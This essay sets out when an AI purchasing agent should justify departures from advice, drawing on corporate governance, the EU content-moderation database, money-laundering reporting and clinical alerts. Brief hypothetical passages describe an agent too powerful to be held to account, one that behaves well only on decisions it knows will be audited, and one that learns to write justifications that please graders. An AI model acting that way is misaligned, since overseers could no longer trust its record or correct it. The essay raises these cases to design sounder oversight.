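# Materiality thresholds: which departures from advice an AI agent must justify

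## The duty to explain departures, and an agent that makes millions of decisions

A materiality threshold separates decisions that need a written explanation from those that do not. Auditors use a similar threshold to decide which errors in a company's accounts matter, and courts use one to decide which false statements to shareholders have legal consequences. An AI agent, a software system that acts on its own, needs such a threshold when it must consider advice but may decide against it.

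The adviser is the person, body or system whose recommendation the agent must obtain or consider, but need not follow. A departure is a decision that differs from the advice, including a decision to do nothing when the advice was to act. A justification is a written reason for a departure, addressed to a named reader. The agent also keeps a log entry, an automatic record, for every departure. The materiality threshold determines which departures need a justification as well.

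A person who departs from advice a few times a year can explain each departure, and someone else can read each explanation. An agent that makes millions of decisions a month can also explain each of its departures, but no staff of ordinary size can read all the explanations.

### Comply or explain

The best-known duty to explain departures comes from British corporate governance, the rules and customs for how boards run companies. In 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a Code of Best Practice for boards. Among other things, it recommended that each board have an audit committee with at least three non-executive directors, who sit on the board without managing the company. The London Stock Exchange let companies depart from the code but required them to "comply or explain". Cambridge Judge Business School describes this as stating how far they conformed and, where they did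 not, exactly to what degree and why. The Cadbury Code later became the Combined Code and then the UK Corporate Governance Code, and Mondaq's *Celebrating the silver anniversary of the original report* ranks it among Britain's successful exports.

Explaining a departure is different from asking permission for it. A company with only two non-executive directors on its audit committee publishes its reason for shareholders to judge. It does not ask the Exchange to approve the departure. A request for approval hands the decision to the approver, and nothing happens until that person answers.

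When reviewers are busy, requiring an AI agent to get approval either delays its decisions or leads tired reviewers to approve requests without reading them. An agent that only has to justify its decisions can carry on whether or not anyone reads the justifications. This makes justification much easier to use at scale, but it also makes it harder to notice when the process fails. Reviewers may also read a justification only after the damage is done, so an organisation that wants to prevent a certain kind of decision should require approval for it.

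A duty to explain leaves the decision with the agent but still influences it. Germany adopted comply or explain in 2002, in section 161 of its Stock Corporation Act. Every year the management board and the supervisory board of a listed company must declare which recommendations of the German Corporate Governance Code they follow, which they do not, and why not. The code also contains "suggestions", which a company may ignore without declaring or explaining it. According to Mülbert (2013), in *Comply or Explain im deutschen Aktienrecht und EU-Hintergrund*, companies followed on average 81.9% of the recommendations and 64.1% of the suggestions. The suggestions go further than the recommendations, which could explain part of the gap. But after four suggestions became recommendations in 2012, companies followed those four much more often. Mülbert takes this as a possible sign of the pressure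 that the duty to explain exerts. He also cites a 2012 study in which about 41% of the companies felt so much pressure to follow the code that they found departures practically impossible, even where they had good grounds.

These companies worried about how investors would react to a departure. An AI agent has no share price, but it could face similar pressure if its developers or operators rated it lower whenever a departure drew questions. The agent would then learn to follow advice that it had good grounds to reject. This is a reason to exempt minor departures, apart from saving readers' time.

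### A duty with no threshold

Some duties to explain apply to every departure, however small. Section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* contains one. Before setting a carbon budget, which limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions over a period of years, a British minister must take into account the advice of the Committee on Climate Change. If the minister sets the budget "at a different level from that recommended by the Committee", the minister must publish a statement of the reasons under subsection (4). The subsection makes no exception for small differences, so a budget one tonne above the advice would require a statement. The Committee must also give reasons for its advice, so readers can compare the two arguments.

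Ministers can follow this rule easily because they seldom set a carbon budget. The Climate Change Committee, as the adviser now calls itself, counts seven budgets in law, running to 2042. That is roughly one decision every two and a half years since 2008. Ministers must also by law set budgets at least 12 years in advance, so Parliament, journalists and campaigners have plenty of time to study a statement before the budget takes effect.

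Very little of this carries over to an agent that departs from advice thousands of times a day, but it does apply to decisions the agent makes only a few times a year, such as signing a ten-year contract. For those decisions, the simplest rule is to require a justification for every departure, without measuring anything.

### When a departure is material

A departure is material if knowing about it would change the judgement of the person who relies on the record. The word "material" therefore has no definite meaning unless the threshold specifies who that person is and what they have to judge. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent departs from advice by buying infusion tubing with a different connector at the same price. A finance director checking the month's spending doesn't need to know this, but a pharmacist checking whether the tubing fits the pumps on the wards does.

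German courts have had to turn this idea into a test of how false a company's declaration about the governance code must be to count as a grave breach of duty. Each year the shareholders of a German company vote on whether to approve the conduct of its two boards. The vote does not release board members from claims for damages, but it affects their reputations. A shareholder can challenge an approval in court if the board members had gravely breached their duties.

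The Federal Court of Justice answered in two 2009 rulings. In February, in Kirch/Deutsche Bank, it required that the declaration differ from the company's actual practice on a "not insignificant point". In September it explained what makes a point significant. According to Mülbert, an objective shareholder must have regarded the missing or incorrect information as necessary for taking part in the meeting properly. The recommendation must also have some weight, and it matters whether the shareholder could have learned the truth elsewhere, such as from the daily press. Mondaq's *Dieselgate settlements BGH declares shareholders resolution void* describes much the same test for the notice that calls a shareholders' meeting, which is whether a reasonably informed shareholder would have considered the omitted information material.

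Two features of this test are worth borrowing. It is based on a reasonable reader, so one reviewer's particular interest does not make a departure material. It also depends on what the reader already knows. If every hospital buyer has heard that a glove factory burned down, justifying each order that avoids that factory gives them no new information.

However, an AI agent needs the test to decide which departures it must justify, and German law uses it for a different purpose. A German company must explain every departure from a recommendation, even a trivial one. Courts consider materiality only afterwards, when they decide whether a false declaration has consequences for the vote. Mülbert notes that the courts had not settled whether a departure that the company disclosed but explained too thinly could also count as a significant point. That case is the closest to an AI agent that logs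 a departure without giving a proper reason.

German law limits the number of explanations in another way, by sorting the advice beforehand. When Mülbert wrote, the code had 96 recommendations, which trigger the duty to explain, and 7 suggestions, which do not. An adviser to an AI agent could mark its advice in the same way with almost no effort. But such marks don't reflect the size of a departure. Paying 1% more than the recommended price and paying three times that price would both be departures from the same recommendation.

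German law also allows a shortcut that an AI agent should probably not have. A board that departs from individual recommendations must name each one and give a coherent reason, which can be short, but a board that rejects the whole code need only give one general reason. Investors will notice when a company does this, but an agent with the same option could cover a month of departures with one sentence about why it no longer follows its adviser.

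An agent would also have far more departures to assess than a company or a court. A company that follows 81.9% of 96 recommendations has about 17 departures to explain in a year, and an interested investor can read 17 explanations in an afternoon. A court applies the test to one declaration at a time, long after the event and with lawyers arguing both sides. An agent would have to apply it to thousands of departures a day, before anyone has read the explanations. The test is also circular, because the only sure way to find out whether a reason would change a reader's judgement is to have the reader read it. A workable threshold therefore has to rely on things that are easy to measure, such as the money involved or how far the decision is from the advice. It will sometimes select reasons that wouldn't change the reader's judgement and miss some that would.

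### A purchasing agent with ten readers

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI agent to buy its supplies, from saline and surgical gloves to replacement parts for scanners. The group's purchasing office is the adviser and maintains standing recommendations on product, supplier, quantity and price. The agent must consult the recommendation before each decision but may decide otherwise. Ten members of staff read its justifications.

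| Quantity | Monthly figure |
|---|---|
| Decisions by the agent | 2,000,000 |
| Share that are departures | 3% |
| Departures | 60,000 |
| Readers | 10 |
| Reading hours per reader | 150 |
| Justifications read per hour | 4 |
| Reading capacity | 6,000 |

Reading capacity is the number of justifications that the reviewers can examine properly in a given period. Here it is 10 × 150 × 4 = 6,000 a month, which is one departure in ten. More generally, if the agent makes *N* decisions, a share *d* of which are departures, and *R* readers work *h* hours each at *r* justifications an hour, the share of departures that they can read is

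*R* × *h* × *r* / (*N* × *d*).

The hospital group can change some of these numbers more easily than others. Reading all 60,000 justifications at the same pace would take 15,000 hours, or a hundred readers instead of ten. Reading twice as fast would raise the share read to one in five, but would leave seven and a half minutes for each justification, which may not be enough to look up the recommendation, the order and the state of the stock. The agent's workload can also double within weeks if the group takes over more hospitals. With the same ten readers, the share read would then drop to one in twenty, even though the agent is as careful as before.

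An AI agent that has just compared two suppliers can add a paragraph explaining its choice with almost no extra effort, and it can do so 60,000 times. For a human official, the effort of writing slightly discourages departures and limits how much material reaches the reader. Without that limit, an AI agent can produce far more justifications than ten people can read. The purpose of the threshold is therefore to ration the readers' attention, which is the scarce resource. In the example, a threshold that selects more than 6,000 departures a month produces justifications that nobody will examine properly, while selecting 6,000 at random wastes most of the readers' time on minor purchases such as gloves.

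AI companies already face a version of this shortage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The article connects this with Amdahl's Law, the principle from computer engineering that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the speed of the whole. In one future that Anthropic sketches, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with humans still in control of the direction. Each person would then answer for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now.

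AI agents are also working unsupervised for longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can measure. Such a long task involves many small choices, and some of them will differ from the advice the system received at the start. Code review differs somewhat from reading justifications, since a reviewer usually has to approve code before anyone uses it, but human attention is scarce in both.

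### An agent that nobody can hold to the duty

In the cases so far, someone can enforce the duty to justify. The Stock Exchange can censure a company, and shareholders can go to court. The hospital group can narrow the agent's powers or switch it off. But an agent could be too powerful for anyone to do any of this. It would still receive advice and might write justifications, but a reader who found one unconvincing could do nothing about it.

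Such an agent has to hold itself to the threshold. Nobody else can stop it from raising the threshold until no departure qualifies, so the rule is only as dependable as the agent's disposition to keep it. The rule is still useful because people who cannot overrule the agent can plan around its decisions if they know which ones went against advice and why, and the agent loses very little by telling them. They can also keep a copy of the original rule and compare it with the agent's later conduct, if they can still see enough of that conduct.

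German boards may abandon a recommendation of the governance code in the middle of the year, even one they had declared they would follow, but they must publish the change without delay. A powerful agent could adopt a similar rule for its materiality threshold and treat any change to it as a departure that always needs a justification. The comparison is weak on enforcement, which matters most, because a German board that quietly breaks the rule can end up in court. An agent's rule could at most warn outsiders early that the agent has stopped restraining itself.

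## What happens when every decision must carry a reason

A British minister can explain every departure from the advice on carbon budgets because there are so few. The European Union has imposed a similar duty on billions of decisions, while the rules for banks and hospitals set thresholds so low that they exclude very little. Researchers have studied how useful the resulting explanations are and, in a trial with American doctors, measured how a duty to explain changed the decisions.

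### Content moderation in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires companies that host users' content to send a user a statement of reasons whenever they remove that user's content or restrict access to it. The statement must set out the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or contractual rule the company relied on. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also send a copy without personal data to a public database. The duty does not depend on how much is at stake. A marketplace must send the seller a statement when it rejects a blurred photograph of a pram, as must a social network when it removes a politician's speech.

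On 16 November 2026, the database's search page listed 4,703,188,975 statements (Brandes 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). The page keeps each statement for 180 days, so this is about 26 million a day. At the pace of the readers in the hospital example, reading all the listed statements would take about 1.3 million people working full-time.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed a lower count in early September 2026, with 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The true share is probably higher, because some of the platforms' entries are hard to believe. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms with those platforms' own periodic reports. Facebook and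 Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as free of automation, though it made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared.

Those eight platforms filed their 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, about a sixth of what the whole database received in six months of 2026. Much of the rest seems to come from online shopping. Maynard's blog post *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* attributes the large majority of all statements to Google Shopping, almost all of them about product listings outside the marketplace's scope. His monthly total is about three times the official one, so his figures are rough, but the Commission's list of the most common violations also has unsafe products and consumer information near the top. Anyone studying how platforms treat political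 speech has to find the relevant statements among an enormous number about delisted products.

None of these decisions departs from advice, because a platform applying its own rules has no adviser. Someone reading a statement therefore has no opposing recommendation to compare it with. The database is still useful evidence about the effect of volume, because it shows what companies write when they must give a reason for each of millions of decisions.

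Platforms often explain very little. Brandes examined 25 statements, one each from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. In the one statement that passed both readings, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension didn't use. Another platform filled the compulsory field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is tiny, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

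Larger studies have similar findings, however. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, summarise earlier findings that the free text is often formulaic and that platforms seldom use the optional fields. They also cite an estimate, from a 2023 sample, that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law. They partly blame the form. Its catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", includes nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories on the same list, so a platform can choose the vague label without writing anything false.

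Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They describe the lack of context for individual decisions as a major drawback, because the platforms name the grounds mechanically and nothing links a statement to the content it concerns. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, used eight times as many statements, 3.52 billion from 20 months, and still concluded that the database falls short of its objectives. They trace part of the failure to the design of the form and the means of access, which would limit researchers even if every platform filled in the form perfectly.

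Papaevangelou and Votta used the database to show that platforms applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across the European Economic Area, and that automated detection was associated with faster enforcement. They also cite a comparison showing that X sent the Commission 466,000 statements for a period in which its own report listed more than 2 million moderation actions. Researchers drew these findings from dates, counts and tick-boxes, and hardly needed the written reasons. The statements work reasonably well as log entries but badly as justifications, which is an argument for having an AI agent log every departure and justify only some.

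A log can be missing many entries if the decision-maker keeps it. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found about 170,000 statements in the database for measures that YouTube took on its own initiative against user content under its terms. YouTube's own report listed about 30 million such measures. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days of that half-year. The hospital group should therefore have its ordering system write the log entries, so the purchasing agent can't leave any out.

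The user whose post disappeared is better placed than the researchers, with one statement to read instead of billions. It concerns a decision the user cares about and comes with information on how to contest it. The studies cover the public copies, so the versions that users receive may also be more informative. The hospital group could likewise send each ward only the justifications for departures that affect its own supplies. A ward sister who gets three a week might read them all, but she may not know enough about prices or contracts to judge them.

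### How fear of punishment dilutes reports

Platforms write so many statements because the law requires one each time. Banks have more discretion because they only have to report transactions they suspect of being money laundering, but they can still report far too many. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of this over-reporting. In the model, banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to a government agency, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. A bank that fails to report laundering pays a fine. When the fine is too high, banks protect themselves by also reporting less suspicious transactions, so the agency learns less from each report.

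A simplified calculation with invented figures shows the mechanism. A report costs the bank an amount *c* to prepare. Staying silent about a transaction that has a probability *p* of being laundering exposes the bank to a fine *F*, so the expected cost of silence is *p* × *F*. The bank reports whenever

*p* × *F* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *F*.

Suppose each report costs a bank €50. The bank sees 100 highly suspicious transactions, of which 30% are laundering, and 10,000 slightly odd ones, of which 0.5% are. If the fine for failing to report laundering is €5,000, not reporting a slightly odd transaction costs the bank €25 on average, so it reports only the highly suspicious ones. If the fine is €50,000, the average cost rises to €250, and the bank reports all 10,100 transactions. The agency has enough staff to investigate only 100 reports and can't tell from the reports which are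 serious.

| | Fine of €5,000 | Fine of €50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 10,100 |
| Cases of laundering among them | 30 | 80 |
| Cases that 100 investigations find, on average | 30 | 0.8 |

The higher fine puts 50 more cases of laundering in the agency's files but makes the agency much less likely to find any of them. If the bank reported every transaction, the agency would know no more about where to look than if the bank reported none.

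The result depends on the agency being unable to rank the reports. If the bank honestly marked each one as strong or weak, the agency could start with the strong ones and lose nothing. But a bank that marked a report as weak would look careless if the transaction turned out to be laundering, so the fear that leads it to send too many reports also gives it a reason to exaggerate them.

Takáts considers the empirical evidence consistent with his model, and another study gives it some support. To reduce over-reporting, the United States and Europe replaced fixed reporting rules with a system in which banks judge the risk themselves. In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, Unger and van Waarden (2009) found that reports still increased in most countries while the quality of the information fell. The Netherlands was an exception.

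*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This fits the calculation above if the inspected banks had been reporting too little. In that case, the first extra reports made under pressure are useful, and the dilution begins later, when not reporting has become much riskier for a bank than reporting.

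An AI agent could reach that stage almost at once. Writing a justification takes it almost no effort, so *c* is close to zero, and so is *c* / *F* for almost any penalty. Suppose the hospital group's developers penalize the purchasing agent whenever it omits a justification that someone later wanted, but never for writing a needless one. The agent would then learn to justify all 60,000 departures. Reducing the penalty would barely help. The group would have to give the agent a reason to ration its justifications, for example by allowing it only as many a month as the ten readers can examine, although choosing the cut-off well takes more than matching that number.

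### Why doctors override computer alerts

Hospitals offer a closer comparison, because their doctors do depart from advice. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact badly, the prescribing software displays a warning. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. Many systems ask doctors who override it to give a reason, which is a short justification for departing from the software's advice.

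Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, or about 92%.

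The reasons the Medina doctors gave are not very informative. The most common was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). These are promises, so a reader would have to look for the test results to find out whether a doctor went on to monitor the patient. A doctor who did adjust the dose as recommended took much of the advice, so some of the overrides were hardly departures from it.

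A purchasing agent could produce the same kind of entry by writing that it "will review the supplier next month". This is easier to deal with than a vague reason because the hospital group can check it automatically. If the agent must name an action and a date, the ordering system can look for that action on that date and alert a reader only if it is missing.

A high override rate can reflect poor alerts rather than reckless doctors. At one large academic medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, and a later review classified 92% of these as clinically insignificant. If staff had been required to justify every override, they would have had to explain why they dismissed about 44 insignificant alerts per admission. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. The new version produced 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it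 better.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding useless alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians miss true warnings as well. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians gave each alert less attention as the number of alerts per patient visit rose. An AI agent probably won't tire of warnings as clinicians do, but the people who read its justifications will tire of reading them.

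The medical centre solved its problem by improving the advice. If a purchasing agent departs from the same recommendation a thousand times in a month, the recommendation may be out of date. The purchasing office would learn more from one explanation of all thousand cases, with a proposed correction, than from a thousand separate explanations.

### A trial with antibiotic prescriptions

Writing a reason also affects the person who writes it. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections that are not bacterial, which the drugs cannot treat. Most earlier campaigns to reduce this assumed that doctors did not know the guidelines. A group of American researchers suspected that many did, and tried methods from psychology and behavioural economics instead. Meeker and colleagues published the main results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016.

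The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The researchers randomly assigned whole medical practices to eight groups, one for each possible combination of three measures, including none. One measure showed doctors other treatments on the screen when they ordered an antibiotic. Another emailed them comparisons of their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest inappropriate antibiotics. The third, called "accountable justification", required a written reason. Doctors in every group first completed a course on the guidelines.

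*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how accountable justification worked in a smaller pilot trial. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a reason in free text. It warned that the reason would appear in the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record would contain the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Doctors could still prescribe without anyone's approval, but following the guideline was now easier because cancelling the order required no explanation.

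*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that, in the main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell 7.0 percentage points more under the duty to justify than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). This effect is substantial given that doctors can leave the on-screen justification box empty.

The pilot shows why a comparison group matters. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell et al., 2016) covered 3,276 visits in the year before the pilot and 3,099 in the pilot year. The prescribing rate for infections that did not call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers found no significant link between this fall and any of the three measures. The course on the guidelines may have caused it, or the doctors may have been more careful because they knew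 their prescribing was being tracked. A hospital that had introduced the duty that year without random assignment could easily have credited it with the whole drop. An operator who sees an AI agent depart from advice less often after a new duty to justify could make the same mistake.

### When the duty deters good departures

The antibiotic trial counted prescriptions that the guidelines rightly advised against. The pilot's alert also did not appear for patients whose chronic illnesses exempted them from the guideline, which removed many of the cases where a doctor would have been right to depart from it. Almost all the prescriptions that the requirement to give a reason prevented were therefore ones that patients were better off without. The trial could not show how the same requirement would affect decisions where the advice is often wrong.

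Having to explain every departure from advice may discourage even justified departures. Some German companies felt unable to depart from the governance code even when they had good grounds. A purchasing agent under similar pressure might keep ordering gloves from the recommended supplier after a fire has destroyed its factory, because following the recommendation never requires an explanation.

Whether the duty does more good than harm depends on which departures it prevents. Suppose that 12,000 of the purchasing agent's 60,000 monthly departures are mistakes that cost €100 each, and the other 48,000 save €50 each. If the duty makes the agent give up one departure in ten, regardless of merit, the hospital group avoids €120,000 in losses but forgoes €240,000 in savings. If the duty prevents four in ten mistakes but only one in ten good departures, the group avoids €480,000 in losses and still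 forgoes €240,000 in savings.

There is some reason to expect the more favourable pattern from doctors. A doctor with a sound medical reason can type it in a few seconds. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic because the patient insisted must admit this where colleagues can read it, invent a reason, or accept the default sentence. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature* links the prompt to the effort of typing and the social influence of a publicly visible reason. Both are a greater burden for a doctor who has no good reason to give.

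It would be unwise to rely on effort or embarrassment to deter an AI agent from bad departures. The agent can write a plausible paragraph for a bad departure as easily as for a good one, and it is unclear whether an AI system has anything like embarrassment. Developers could create a substitute for embarrassment by having readers grade the justifications and training the agent on the grades. The agent might then avoid departures that it can't defend, but it might also learn to write defences that please the readers. To discourage that, readers would have to check the stock levels, prices and delivery dates in a justification against the hospital's records, and give no credit for fluent writing.

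The findings about readers apply much better to AI agents. Investigators with 10,100 reports and time for 100 face the same problem whether a nervous banker or a software agent wrote the reports. An AI agent may make the problem worse, because its weak justifications will probably be better written than "VIDE" and take longer to recognize as weak.

The hospital group can at least test how its own agent responds to having to give reasons, and more cleanly than the researchers could with doctors. It can give the agent the same 10,000 past decisions twice, with and without an instruction to justify every departure, and see which departures disappear. For many of those orders, the group already knows whether the recommended supplier delivered on time, so it can estimate how many of the departures that disappeared would have been worth making.

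## Where to set the cut-off

If the purchasing agent is limited to the 6,000 justifications a month that its ten readers can examine, we still have to decide which departures it should justify and whether ten is the right number of readers. Both decisions depend on the value of reading a justification.

### The value of a reading

Reading a justification saves money only if the departure is a mistake, the reader notices, and the group can still avoid some of the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the departure is a mistake, *q* the probability that a reader notices a mistake, and *L*, the hardest of these to measure, the loss that the group then avoids. A reading saves *p* × *q* × *L* on average. If it costs *c*, it is worthwhile when

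*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*p* × *q*).

Suppose that 2% of the purchasing agent's departures are serious mistakes, that readers notice half of them, and that each reading takes a quarter of an hour at €100 an hour, which costs €25. The cut-off is then 25 / (0.02 × 0.5) = €2,500. At that level, 100 readings cost €2,500 and cover two mistakes, and readers notice one of them and save €2,500. Small mistakes may be far more common, but even if one departure in five were a €100 mistake, a €25 reading would save only €10 on average.

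The group may have too few readers for this cut-off. Suppose it reserves 4,000 of its 6,000 monthly readings for departures above the cut-off and uses the rest for random checks below it. If more than 4,000 departures a month exceed €2,500, the cut-off has to rise. If it rises to €10,000, the group is acting as if a reading cost 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = €100. A reading actually costs €25, so the group is forgoing readings just below the cut-off that would save almost €100 each.

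An eleventh reader would cost €15,000 a month and examine another 600 justifications. If these all came from just below the €10,000 line, reading them would save nearly €60,000. On these figures, the group should keep hiring until the line is back down to €2,500. If it sets the line only by how much its current staff can read, it may never notice that it has too few readers.

Spending longer on each justification raises both *q* and *c*. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar choice, in which a worker hands a task to an AI system and decides how thoroughly to check the result. The worker's gain from checking has the same form as the rule above, the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of detecting the error, times the value of correcting it, minus the cost of checking.

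They show that a small difference in checking skill can lead to a large difference in behaviour. With €3,000 at stake, a reader who notices half the mistakes saves €30 per reading, which is more than the reading costs, while a reader who notices 40% saves only €24, which is less. The first could reasonably examine every such justification and the second none. The workers in the model also weigh their effort against the personal consequences of an error, so they may stop checking when their employer would want them to continue. The hospital group should measure *q*, for example by adding justifications with known mistakes to the readers' queues.

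### The agent's record and the quality of the advice

The cut-off should rise as the agent's record improves. If 8% of its departures are serious mistakes, the cut-off is €625, but if only 0.5% are, it is €10,000.

Better advice should lower the cut-off. At an error rate of 2%, the 60,000 monthly departures include 1,200 serious mistakes and 58,800 others. Suppose most of the others happen because the purchasing office's recommendations are out of date. If the office updates them, nine in ten of these other departures disappear, but the agent still makes its 1,200 mistakes. That leaves 7,080 departures, of which 17% are mistakes, and the cut-off falls to about €295. It falls because a departure from good advice is more likely to be a mistake than a departure from outdated advice, even though the agent is no worse than before. The ten readers could also now examine most of the remaining departures.

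A good record may mean little if the agent knew which decisions people would examine. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2025) studies an administrator who repeatedly funds an agency without knowing whether it is committed to carrying out its projects or would divert the money when it would gain from doing so. For each project, the administrator decides whether to fund it and whether to put it under an audit programme, and the agency learns of the decision before it acts.

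In the paper's equilibrium, the administrator audits every project until the probability that the agency is committed reaches 1 minus the cost of the audit programme divided by the benefit of the project. The required probability is 90% if the programme costs a tenth of the benefit and 95% if it costs a twentieth, so cheaper audits raise the standard for trust. After the agency meets that standard, the administrator audits only some of its projects. An agency willing to divert money behaves well on those projects and diverts the money for the rest, so it can collect clean audits indefinitely.

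A purchasing agent that knows the cut-off is €2,500 also knows which of its departures from advice people review. If it exploits this, a clean record above the cut-off is no evidence of how it behaves below it. The record would be better evidence if the agent made only honest errors, because it would make those on both sides of the cut-off. The group can't easily tell which kind of agent it has, so it should raise the cut-off only on the basis of checks the agent could not predict.

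### When an agent should act and when it should ask

An error rate of 2% is an average, and some departures are much more likely to be mistakes than others. For a €1,000 order with a 10% chance of being a mistake, reading the justification saves €50 on average. For a €5,000 order with a 0.5% chance, it saves €12.50. An agent that could estimate these chances should justify the smaller order but not the larger one.

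DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study how well language models make a similar choice. An agent predicts what a person would decide, and then either acts on its prediction or escalates, which means passing the decision to the person. Escalating costs an amount *e* in human labour. A wrong act costs a larger amount *w*, and a right one costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability *r*, acting costs (1 − *r*) × *w* on average. The agent should therefore escalate when this exceeds *e*, that is, when

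*r* < 1 − *e* / *w*.

They prove that this is the only threshold that minimizes the expected loss, if the agent estimates *r* accurately. When the loss from a wrong act is four times the loss from an escalation, the agent should act only if it is at least 75% sure.

The hospital group's rule has almost the same form. The agent should write a justification when its confidence is below 1 − *c* / (*q* × *L*), which is 98% for a departure with €2,500 at stake. The rule includes *q* because a reader may miss the mistake, whereas in the theorem the person who receives an escalated decision always gets it right. Escalating a decision is also more like asking for approval than writing a justification.

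Eight models predicted decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan and whether a comment was toxic. Before each prediction, the model received a hint about how accurate a simple statistical prediction was for cases of that kind. Each model's threshold is the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column below gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be right.

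| Model | Its own threshold | Cost of a wrong act relative to an escalation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |

The models were given no information about costs in this test, so none of their thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator with a cost ratio of 4 needs a threshold of 75%, and would get far too few escalations from GPT-5-mini and far too many from Llama 4 Maverick. On the fitted line, the two models with thresholds over 100% would escalate most decisions even when they were certain to be right. Newer models may do better, but size didn't predict the threshold among these eight. The thresholds of the two GPT-5 models, for example, differ by 38 percentage points.

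The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. A model's average estimate can hide errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one type of loan case and 27 points too high for one type of comment.

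An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will in effect use a threshold of 65% when it means to use 75%. At 65% accuracy, acting costs 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times as much as escalating. Much smaller errors matter for the purchasing agent because its decisions are nearly always right. If it estimates its accuracy at 99% when it is really 98%, it will apply a cut-off of €5,000 instead of €2,500. Shaikh (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* about agents that may escalate mid-task. His bound on the extra cost depends on how well calibrated the agent's confidence is, and he considers "confidently wrong" predictions the failure that matters most.

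Telling models how much worse a wrong act was than an escalation helped some more than others. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong act was four times as bad, its share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length as well raised the share to 78.8%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's share from 64.7% to 87.1%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose almost perfectly, even on a type of decision missing from the training.

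However, the trained model relied on the hint. Without it, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but could not judge how often it was wrong. The hospital group should therefore supply the accuracy figure itself, using the agent's past error rate for each type of purchase.

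A separate model can also estimate the chance of error. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained one for content moderation, using signals such as the probabilities the language model assigned to its possible answers. They calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by the theorem above, it pays only when the chance of an error exceeds 64%. The language models were wrong in 10% to 20% of cases in one dataset, so reviewing an average decision would waste money.

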